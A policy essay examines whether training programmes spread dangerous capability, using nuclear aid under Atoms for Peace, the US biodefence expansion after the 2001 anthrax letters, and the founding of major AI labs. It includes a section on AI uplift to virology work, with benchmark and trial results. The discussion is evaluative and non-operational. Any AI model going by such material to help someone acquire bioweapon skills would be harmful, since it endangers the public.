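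Miller's own study reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fuhrmann's, though on a different question. He asked whether countries with nuclear energy programmes, meaning reactors that generate electricity, were more likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons. He treated each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation and compared those with power reactors to those without.

| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Observations |
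|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme if only finished reactors are counted, but more than twice as likely if reactors still being built are included. The percentages behind this comparison represent few cases, since 0.51% of 780 is only four. About fifteen countries in the whole table started a weapons programme, so moving one country to another row can change the result. Miller found this with Iran, which had stopped work on its power reactor when it began its weapons programme. Leaving Iran out changed the raw comparison from borderline statistically significant to far from significant.

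Rich industrial countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and more able to build bombs, so Miller then adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity. After this adjustment, a country with a reactor operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller ran nine versions of the analysis, with different measures of nuclear power and different adjustments. Nuclear power was associated with lower odds of seeking a weapon in seven of them, but the association was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine.

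He then looked at whether the 17 weapons programmes active since 1954 were more likely to succeed in countries that also had an energy programme. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. A single country again makes a large difference. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s, and counting those as an energy programme would change the success rates to 50% with an energy programme and about 29% without. With other researchers' lists of weapons programmes, though, the advantage mostly disappears or reverses.

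Miller admits that so few cases make a real effect hard to detect, but argues that an effect as strong as many experts have claimed should still have produced large positive estimates. Most of his estimates are small and negative. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect of power stations, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

Miller's study is also weak evidence about the effects of training. He leaves out research reactors and says he is not testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons. He thinks such a test would be close to a tautology, because nobody can build a bomb without some nuclear knowledge. But Atoms for Peace mostly supplied research reactors and know-how. In his data, a country with two hundred foreign-trained physicists and a research reactor counts as having no energy programme, so it is part of the baseline against which he compares countries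 that have one. Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right if early training and research reactors bring a country closer to a bomb and power stations add little after that.

In any case, Miller's tautology point does not fully hold. A weapons programme obviously needs trained people, but a foreign training scheme may not add enough of them to matter. Miller cites work by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke linking a country's underlying nuclear capacity to its chance of seeking or acquiring weapons. Their measure includes uranium deposits and electricity production as well as engineers and nuclear scientists, so it does not isolate training either.

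### Countries that already wanted the bomb

All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to ask for help with peaceful nuclear technology, so the countries that receive help may be the ones most likely to build a bomb anyway.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 already want the bomb. Fifteen of those 20 sign up for foreign nuclear training, but only 25 of the other 80 do. The training has no effect, and 40% of the countries that want the bomb start a weapons programme whether or not they were trained, while the other countries never start one. Six of the 40 trained countries (15%) therefore start a programme, compared with two of the 60 untrained countries (about 3%). Training would wrongly appear to make a weapons programme between four and five times as likely.

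Some of Miller's cases suggest that the wish for a bomb often came before the civilian programme. In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, the weapons programme began before work on the first power reactor. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the groundwork for a bomb, which it never built.

Researchers can adjust for observable reasons to want a bomb, such as a hostile neighbour or a recent military dispute. They can also make sure that the help came before the weapons programme, as Miller does with a one-year gap. Neither method accounts for private intentions, because a government may consider building a bomb and send students abroad for a decade before it takes any step that a historian would record as pursuing one.

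*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), a study of why governments offer nuclear help, finds very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guides their choices. Governments use this help mainly to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. This makes the selection problem worse, because a country with a powerful enemy might also want a bomb. If suppliers instead refused to help countries they suspected of wanting one, the recipients would be unusually peaceful, and the statistics would understate the harm.

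If governments that already want nuclear weapons are the most eager to apply for training, that weakens the claim that training makes countries want the weapons. It does much less to weaken the claim that training helps countries get them, because a government that has already decided to build a bomb gains more from skilled people than one with no interest in it. The training would then go where it can do the most damage.

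### When help gets in the way

Hymans (2011) challenges even the assumption that nuclear help increases a country's ability to build weapons. Using Yugoslavia as his case, he argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of that ability in developing countries. Emigration could be one cause. A physicist who trains in Chicago can get a job there, and a country with thirty good physicists can lose its whole weapons team if ten emigrate. Those who return may prefer open research, with foreign colleagues and published papers, to secret work for the army.

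Yugoslavia considered a nuclear weapon but never seriously pursued one, so the case is at least consistent with his argument. India shows that the argument does not hold everywhere. India must have lost some trained people to emigration too, but Bhabha offered a strong organisation, generous political backing and interesting work, and enough of them stayed. Training could weaken or strengthen a country's programme, depending on what the graduates found when they got home.

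### Inspections, fuel and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best defence of Atoms for Peace is that it also created much of the system that now limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA began work in 1957 with two jobs, which Brown (2012), in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'*, describes as technical cooperation and safeguards. Safeguards are checks that nobody is misusing civil nuclear plants, or diverting their material, to make weapons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Without a programme like Atoms for Peace, there would have been less to offer countries in exchange for promising not to acquire weapons.

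Miller finds some evidence that civil nuclear programmes make a weapons programme harder to hide. In the 60 declassified American intelligence assessments he used, which covered 15 countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme about 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and about 52% of the time when it did not. Greater accuracy explains little of this difference. Analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with nuclear power, where they overestimated the weapons programme 48% of the time, compared with 15% elsewhere. That suspicion still helps if the aim is to avoid being surprised. Countries seeking weapons alongside an energy programme were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

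The sanctions had force because both countries depended on foreign supplies. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons in its power reactors, but the reactors used American heavy water, and using them for a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The enriched uranium would come from the United States, subject to inspections, and the Americans kept its price low partly to encourage this choice. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting about American demands thought they had to give in, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller concedes that these are easy cases for his argument, since both countries were friendly with the United States and had other reasons to comply.

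The system has obvious gaps. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed, while American intelligence expected it to need a foreign reactor. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that inspectors could react quickly enough if a country diverted material, and notes that the IAEA has never settled whether helping countries develop nuclear power or preventing its misuse should come first. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other foreign policy aims seemed more important.

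This defence works much better for reactors than for training. A power station needs new fuel every year or two, and the supplier can threaten to withhold it. An engineer who has learned to extract plutonium needs nothing more from the country that taught him. Inspectors can seal a fuel store and count what is in it, but they cannot check what a graduate does with his knowledge. Foreign courses do help intelligence agencies somewhat by giving them a list of people to watch. But if the United States had offered only training, it would have had very little control over how anyone used the skills it spread.

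Miller suggests that the fear of proliferation may have been partly a self-defeating prophecy, because people who believed that civil programmes would lead to bombs worked for decades to prevent it. The small number of nuclear-armed countries therefore does not show that the fear was exaggerated. Much of this preventive work came late. The United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants only in 1978, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. India had already tested a device in 1974, using material from a reactor it obtained before either rule existed.

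## American biodefence after the 2001 anthrax letters

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States trained other countries' scientists and then had little say in how they used their skills. After 2001, it expanded its own biodefence work (research and preparation against biological attack). The danger of misuse should have been easier to manage, because the new staff mostly worked in American laboratories under American law. But the expansion still gave more people dangerous skills, since those who test vaccines against a lethal germ usually have to know how to handle the germ.

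In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and to members of the media. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials concluded that the country had too few laboratories where scientists could safely develop vaccines and treatments, and Congress paid for more. In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) named its suspect, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence institute.

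### Money, laboratories and people

Much of the research money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), through its institute for allergy and infectious diseases, NIAID. NIAID's biodefence budget grew from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004, or from 2% to 39% of its spending, according to its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Some of this increase was relabelling, since NIAID had previously paid for anthrax and plague research from its general microbiology funds. The new money also supported research on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis, so many people counted as biodefence researchers never worked with a plausible weapon.

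NIAID also set up Regional Centers of Excellence, groups of universities that did biodefence research and trained people for it. Infection Control Today reported that the first eight cost about $350 million over five years. NIAID completed the network with two more, which cost about $80 million over four years. In 2009 it renewed all ten and added an eleventh, for up to $455 million over five years, according to NIH's *NIAID Renews Funding for National Emerging Infectious Diseases Research Network* (2009).

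The researchers needed high-containment laboratories, the top two of the four biosafety levels in American guidelines. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. Choi's *Biocontainment labs awarded* reported grants of more than $380 million to build two national laboratories and nine regional ones. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the country had seven working level 4 laboratories by June 2009, up from five before the attacks, and expected to have 13 once those under construction or planned had opened. The GAO report also has the best figures on level 3 laboratories and their staff.

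| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID research grants for biodefence | 95 (2001) | 741 (2004) |
| State public health laboratories at level 3 | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| Level 3 laboratories registered with the main regulator | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| Of these, laboratories at universities | 120 (2004) | 474 (2008) |
| People that regulator had cleared for access | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |
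| That regulator's inspectors | 25 (2004) | 28 (2008) |

The regulator in the table is the part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that oversees "select agents", the officially listed germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The Department of Agriculture keeps its own, smaller register.

The number of registered laboratories more than tripled, while the number of cleared people rose by only 24%. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people learned to handle dangerous germs. A "laboratory" could be one room or a whole suite, and the cleared staff included guards, maintenance workers and computer technicians. The government also did not require full registration until November 2003, two years into the expansion, so there is no figure for 2001 and nobody can say how many extra people the anthrax letters brought into this work.

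The workforce has since shrunk. The Federal Select Agent Program, which now combines the two registers, counted 8,902 cleared people in its 2024 annual report, fewer than CDC alone had cleared in 2008. But scientists who change jobs keep what they have learned after they come off the register. If a tenth of a workforce of 10,000 left and were replaced each year, there would be 20,000 former staff after twenty years, twice the number on the register. Their skills would fade without practice, though probably not completely.

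### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed the best-known protest against the expansion, an open letter to the director of NIH that was published in Science. They argued mostly that biodefence was taking funds from research that mattered more for public health. By their figures, grants for work on model microorganisms unrelated to biodefence had fallen by 41% since 2001, while grants mentioning agents such as anthrax and plague had risen steeply (UCSF, 2005).

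Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, helped to organise the letter. The journalist John Dudley Miller reported in *Scientists* that Ebright thought critical basic research was going undone and that Americans were now less likely to make the next breakthroughs in microbiology.

NIAID replied that the biodefence money was additional. It counted 3,242 grants outside biodefence in 2001, 3,478 in 2003 and 3,376 in 2004. It also pointed out that the signatories had looked at only four of the 30 panels that reviewed such applications, and had compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter. The shorter period would explain a fall of about 13%, so most of the 41% fall must have another cause, such as the choice of panels. NIAID had the stronger argument about totals. Its figures are weaker evidence against the narrower complaint about model organisms, although it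 said that its awards for bacterial physiology had also risen.

The dispute matters because a field can grow by drawing in people who are already trained. NIAID did not deny that this was happening, and said biodefence gave experienced researchers new opportunities and early-career scientists new chances to train. Its 2004 figures work out to about $640,000 per biodefence grant and $460,000 per other grant, with similar chances of success for applicants. The government was offering a lot of money, and Myers found that it takes a lot of money to move established scientists even a short way from their usual subject.

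Ebright has also long argued that the government should reduce the number of laboratories and people with access to dangerous germs, because each additional one is another chance of an accident or a deliberate release. This argument is much closer to Aird's worry than the letter was.

### More access, more accidents

GAO's experts agreed that more high-containment laboratories mean more total risk, because each one carries some risk, mostly from human error. They could not say whether the risk grows in proportion to the number of laboratories or faster. In 2007 GAO told Congress that the risk would be greater in new laboratories with less experience. In its more cautious 2009 report, GAO said that nobody knew how the risks in new and established laboratories compared.

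An infection at Texas A&M University in 2006 shows how the expansion of biodefence research could cause accidents even among good scientists. A researcher from another laboratory was helping with an experiment on a bacterium that mainly infects animals. She had a doctorate in microbiology and long experience with a different dangerous germ, but no training in this one. She became infected, and 62 days passed before anyone confirmed the diagnosis. GAO suggests that her experience may have given her a false sense of security. When a field grows quickly by recruiting from related fields, many of its researchers will be in the same position.

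The law required the university to report the infection, but it did not do so until an outside watchdog group came across it a year later. CDC's inspectors had visited the campus less than two weeks after the accident and noticed nothing. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered level 3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49, while the budget of the inspectors' programme fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million.

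Still, the record since then is better than the critics' argument might suggest. Registered laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes any exposure of a worker, and none caused an illness. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. This is reassuring about ordinary accidents but much weaker evidence about rare disasters, since twenty years without an epidemic would be likely even if a laboratory caused one once a century.

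### The suspect at Fort Detrick

Bruce Ivins had worked for 28 years at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he helped develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers. Just after the attacks, the FBI took evidence to the institute for analysis, and Ivins examined some of it and advised the investigators. The few people who understood anthrax well enough to help were also the natural suspects.

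In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone. He had killed himself the week before, so the case never went to trial. According to GAO, the main evidence was that Ivins was in charge of a flask of spores with the same genetic mutations as those in the letters, and that he could not adequately explain why he had worked late at night around the time of the mailings. The FBI also believed that he had submitted false samples to mislead investigators. When the Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, it still held him solely responsible.

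In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in a review of the FBI's scientific methods that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source, but the reviewers found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. They did not examine the other evidence or consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI's conclusion could be right, but it depends more on circumstantial evidence than the early announcements implied.

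If Ivins was guilty, one trained person with access to a good laboratory was able to carry out a fatal biological attack. But he had started work about twenty years before the expansion began, so his case doesn't show that a bigger programme creates more dangerous insiders. GAO argues that a bigger programme might, because more laboratories mean a larger pool of experts, any of whom could misuse their skills.

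GAO adds that Ivins would be the only such insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand people had the opportunity. If the risk is proportional to the number of people, doubling the workforce would turn one attack in 60 years into one in 30. But a single case is weak evidence of the true rate, because chance could produce one attack in 60 years whether the average was one every 11 years or one every 2,000. Even the higher rate might be tolerable for anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person, if the research saved enough lives. It would be much harder to defend for a germ that could start a pandemic.

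According to the FBI, Ivins was under pressure at work over an anthrax vaccine whose manufacturer had lost approval to produce it, and he believed the vaccine was essential to the institute's anthrax programme. Nobody has established his motive. But if he wanted publicity to make the country take anthrax more seriously, he succeeded, since NIAID's biodefence budget was nearly forty times larger three years later.

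### Skills that documents do not carry

Critics of the expansion worry about people partly because a written method may not be enough to carry out work in biology. The work may also require tacit knowledge, a concept that comes mainly from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. This includes practised hand movements, a sense of when something looks wrong, and the many small decisions that nobody thinks to write down. People usually learn it by working next to someone who already has it, and training programmes offer that opportunity.

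Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, applied this idea to biological weapons in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). One of her cases is the New York team that built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that part of the work depended on skills their laboratory had built up over years, and that even the laboratory's own newcomers struggled with it. The published paper was accurate but not enough to let a stranger repeat the work, although many commentators had thought the experiment proved that anyone with a sequence and a supplier could make a virus.

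In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar problems inside weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took years to move production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, even though the plant had written instructions and experienced staff from older sites. She thinks management matters as much as individual skill. A team has to keep its experienced members together and share its failures, and secrecy makes both harder. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with scientifically trained members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with them. It later killed people with a chemical weapon.

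On this view, most individual graduates of a biodefence programme pose little danger, since they would have no team or equipment for building a weapon. The danger would be greater if a government or a well-organised group recruited several of them. In the 1990s, American and European governments tried to prevent such recruitment by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

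An insider doesn't face most of these barriers. He already has a working laboratory, a legitimate reason to be there, and colleagues who can help him solve technical problems without knowing his purpose. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he did not need to build a secret organisation because he already worked in an Army laboratory. The need for tacit knowledge makes outsiders less dangerous, but it also makes training and access the most useful things a biodefence programme could give a would-be attacker.

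### Can a language model replace the training?

If an AI model could explain the unwritten parts of laboratory work, known as tacit knowledge, people would no longer need a training programme to learn them. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, that this is already happening. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises the paper, they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities that someone could in principle put into words, so an AI model could give guidance on each one. They conclude that governments and AI companies should stop assuming that the need for tacit knowledge will prevent biological attacks.

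Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but used information from the internet to build a bomb. He had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems, much as a laboratory scientist does. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was more complicated than the routine handling of animal viruses, but he worked with chemicals, and the comparison with biology is their own judgement. One success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Breivik built his bomb in 2011, long before modern language models, so his case is better evidence that determined people can teach themselves than that AI has changed anything.

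The argument also has a gap, because explaining a skill is different from passing it on. A driving instructor can describe every movement needed to park a car, and the pupil will still need several attempts. Only experiments can show how much practice people still need after a good explanation.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to develop in 2025, asks difficult questions about why experiments have gone wrong, often with a photograph. An answer earns credit only if it identifies every correct explanation. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said that expert virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI model about 45%.

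A score twice as high as the experts' is impressive, particularly on problems they considered real obstacles in their work. But the experts who scored 22% were running successful experiments in their own laboratories, where they can try something, look at the result and try again. The test must therefore leave out much of what makes someone good at the job. Moulange accepts that a written test cannot measure physical skills.

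A randomised trial published in February 2026 has since tested the practical side. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. Half could use language models, and the other half had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

Those percentages amount to four people and five people, too few to show that the models made no difference. Given the sampling error, the models could have nearly doubled the success rate or cut it to almost nothing. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated a modest benefit, again with a wide margin of error. The trial shows more clearly that the work was hard for beginners. More than nine in ten people in each group failed, so skill was still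 a serious barrier in mid-2025.

The trial's result may already be out of date because newer models are considerably more capable than the ones it used. No comparable trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Moulange thinks AI gives the most help to people with intermediate skills, who know enough to use good advice but still get stuck. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the AI company Anthropic tested its own models with biologists who had doctorates, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help but Claude 4.5 Opus gave them nearly enough to reach the company's own danger threshold. The biologists did not attempt real laboratory work from beginning to end, and the company was judging its own product. But if the pattern holds, AI makes training more consequential, because a course that turns a beginner into a competent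 technician would also bring them to the level where an AI model can help them most.

### What the country got in return

Supporters of the expansion say it prepared the country for natural epidemics as well as attacks. NIAID reported that its funding rose by 105% for tuberculosis and 270% for salmonella between 2000 and 2004, partly because of biodefence money. It also argued that work on one germ often helps with others, since many bacteria share the same basic biology. The new containment laboratories remained after the fear of anthrax faded, and NIAID's *Emerging Infectious Diseases Research Infrastructure* now describes them as facilities for studying new diseases in general. It lists the Regional Centers only as forerunners of the research centres that NIAID set up in 2014.

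Later epidemics support some of this. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, the United States already had a suitable vaccine because the government had paid for its development in case terrorists used smallpox. Public health laboratories around the country could check for the virus from the start with a test meant for smallpox-like viruses. NIAID's laboratory in Montana had opened a level 4 unit in the years after the anthrax attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists at the laboratory tested the drug remdesivir and the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in monkeys.

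These benefits did not all require more people with access to dangerous germs. The mpox vaccine came from a Danish company under contract, and a government can buy a vaccine without training thousands of scientists. Testing is a better argument for field-building, because every state needed competent staff before anyone knew where the outbreak would be. In 1998, 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a level 3 public health laboratory, and by 2009 all 50 states had one.

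NIAID also used a version of the replaceability argument. It said that the government had already decided to spend the money and would otherwise have given it to another body, such as the Department of Defense, that might not have welcomed university microbiologists. This is a reasonable defence of NIAID's decision to accept the money, but not of the expansion itself, since on this account the country would have had a large biodefence programme either way.

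Public money also paid for some of the research that critics fear most. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding reported that they had made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to predict how flu will behave in people. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, while opponents thought it risked starting the pandemic it was meant to prevent. Influenza was on NIAID's list of biodefence priorities, but NIH had other reasons to study it, and nobody has shown that the experiments depended on the expansion.

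### Vetting the people

The government also greatly expanded the rules on access, which had barely existed before 2001. A 2002 law required every organisation holding select agents to register, and everyone with access to pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and security records. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 4,210 applications for access, including renewals, and barred 18 people. The most common reason, which applied to seven of them, was being in the country unlawfully.

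A records check would probably not have stopped Ivins. He kept his security clearance for years after the attacks and passed a lie detector test about them. The Army certified him under its programme for assessing staff reliability in November 2007, the same month it barred him from its high-containment laboratories. Regulators have since added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents, meant to catch anyone whose state of mind changes after hiring. GAO noted that the government's own biosecurity advisers found little evidence in the late 2000s that such measures can identify a dangerous insider. Some scientists also told GAO that intrusive monitoring damages morale, which could drive good people out of the field.

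The rules also have gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no general federal law governs laboratory safety beyond the rules on select agents, and federal policy mostly does not cover privately funded research. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that in 2014, after a series of safety lapses at CDC, GAO was still calling the oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and self-policing.

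Even so, biodefence has a better chance of controlling its risks than most fields that teach dual-use skills. The government funds much of the work, knows which laboratories hold the listed germs, and can refuse someone access to them. But because the rules apply only to the germs, someone who leaves a registered laboratory for a job elsewhere loses access to them and needs nobody's permission to use what she learned there.

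## Warnings about superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

In the early 2000s, when anyone was free to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do practically any mental task that a person can, a few writers and researchers began to warn about it. The most influential was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build AGI quickly, but soon changed his mind. He came to argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone unless its makers first learned to control it. People who took such warnings seriously went on to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that have done most to bring AGI closer.

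In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot described the remark as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed people like Altman for humanity's coming end, so it isn't careful history. As far as Yudkowsky could remember in December 2022, the two had never met, so any influence he had on Altman must have come through his writing and the people it reached.

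A warning could speed up AI by making the technology look powerful and therefore worth owning, which is Vinsel's argument about criti-hype. It could also bring together a community of worried people who supply each other's companies with staff and money. Once one company exists, fear of it can be a reason to found another.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, worried about AGI well before he started a company to build it, but a promise rather than a warning had drawn him to the subject. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his views around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted decades of exponential growth in computing power. According to TIME, Legg took the prospect seriously enough to return to university, and began a doctorate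 on AI in 2003. The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute later gave him a $10,000 prize.

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg linked Hassabis, an outsider, to the circle around Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Yudkowsky's institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had begun funding work on AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

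Altman was therefore right about DeepMind's funding, although the community's money was only briefly hard to replace. *Book review*, another essay on Mallaby's history, says Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with him. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014, although Facebook had offered more. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started smaller or a couple of years later, but a ten-year delay seems unlikely.

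The founders' concern did much less to attract safety researchers. Legg used to raise the risks of AGI with job applicants to see how comfortable they were with ideas that many people found absurd. But he told Patel that hardly anyone wanted to work on those risks. The first person DeepMind hired to work on them, in about 2013, would only do so part-time because he thought that giving up capabilities research could hurt his career.

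Legg also saw that warnings could backfire. In a 2011 interview, he said too few people were aware of the danger, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk seems to have come to fear AI partly because of DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Hassabis told him in 2012 that AI belonged on his list of threats to humanity, and Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. He later tried to buy the company but lost to Google. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book had brought the argument about uncontrollable AI to a wide audience. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that it was the best thing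 he had seen on the subject, and called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to propose building it. In the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Eisenhower had justified Atoms for Peace in much the same way.

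Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. At the trial in the spring of 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. He traced the company's origin to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for valuing humanity's survival over AI's. He also testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman said the founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict does not settle whether founding OpenAI made AI safer, because the court was deciding whether the company had wronged Musk.

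Both men had reasons to tell the story in a way that suited their case. The 2015 emails are better evidence, because they were written while the two were still friends, and they agree with the testimony about Google. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that the founders considered calling the company "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind. But Altman did not mention Yudkowsky when he first proposed the project to Musk, so the main evidence for the last part of his 2023 remark is his own word. The warnings probably convinced both men that AGI would be enormously important, and Google's lead then gave them a reason to build it themselves.

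Their mission also helped them to hire. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, when Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Musk wrote that the whole point of the public announcement was to attract top talent, and the text he drafted admitted that the pay was low but hoped that the best people would care more about the goal. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. (OpenAI still raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.)

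In January 2016 someone warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher at OpenAI, replied that it should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was trying to draw people to AGI research by describing it as important, publishing its results and offering a good cause, which closely resembles field-building.

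Most of the first recruits already worked in AI, so OpenAI mainly moved researchers around at first. But a bidding war raises salaries for everyone, and high salaries attract students. The mission also gave OpenAI influence over staff who might not have worked for an ordinary company. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case. Fortune (2025) quotes a passage about the charter and mission serving "as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". If that were true, the manipulation would only have worked on people who cared about the mission.

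People worried about AI also gave OpenAI money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had become the main funder of AI safety, granted it $30 million over three years, and the foundation's director joined the board to gain some influence over a company that might matter a great deal. The grant was large for the time, as Musk gave $38 million altogether. As with Thiel, this money arrived while the company still needed relatively little. According to OpenAI, Sutskever had concluded by July 2017 that the company's spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

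### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei had thought about AGI safety for a long time before he founded a company. Legg told Patel that he and Amodei had known each other since about 2005 and had talked about it on and off ever since. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei was one of its advisers and shared a house with its director when it made its grant to OpenAI, where he worked.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3, a 2020 language model much larger than any before it. He left at the end of that year, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving as they grew, but that making them safe would take more than making them larger. The founders were among the people most worried about large models and also among the best at building them.

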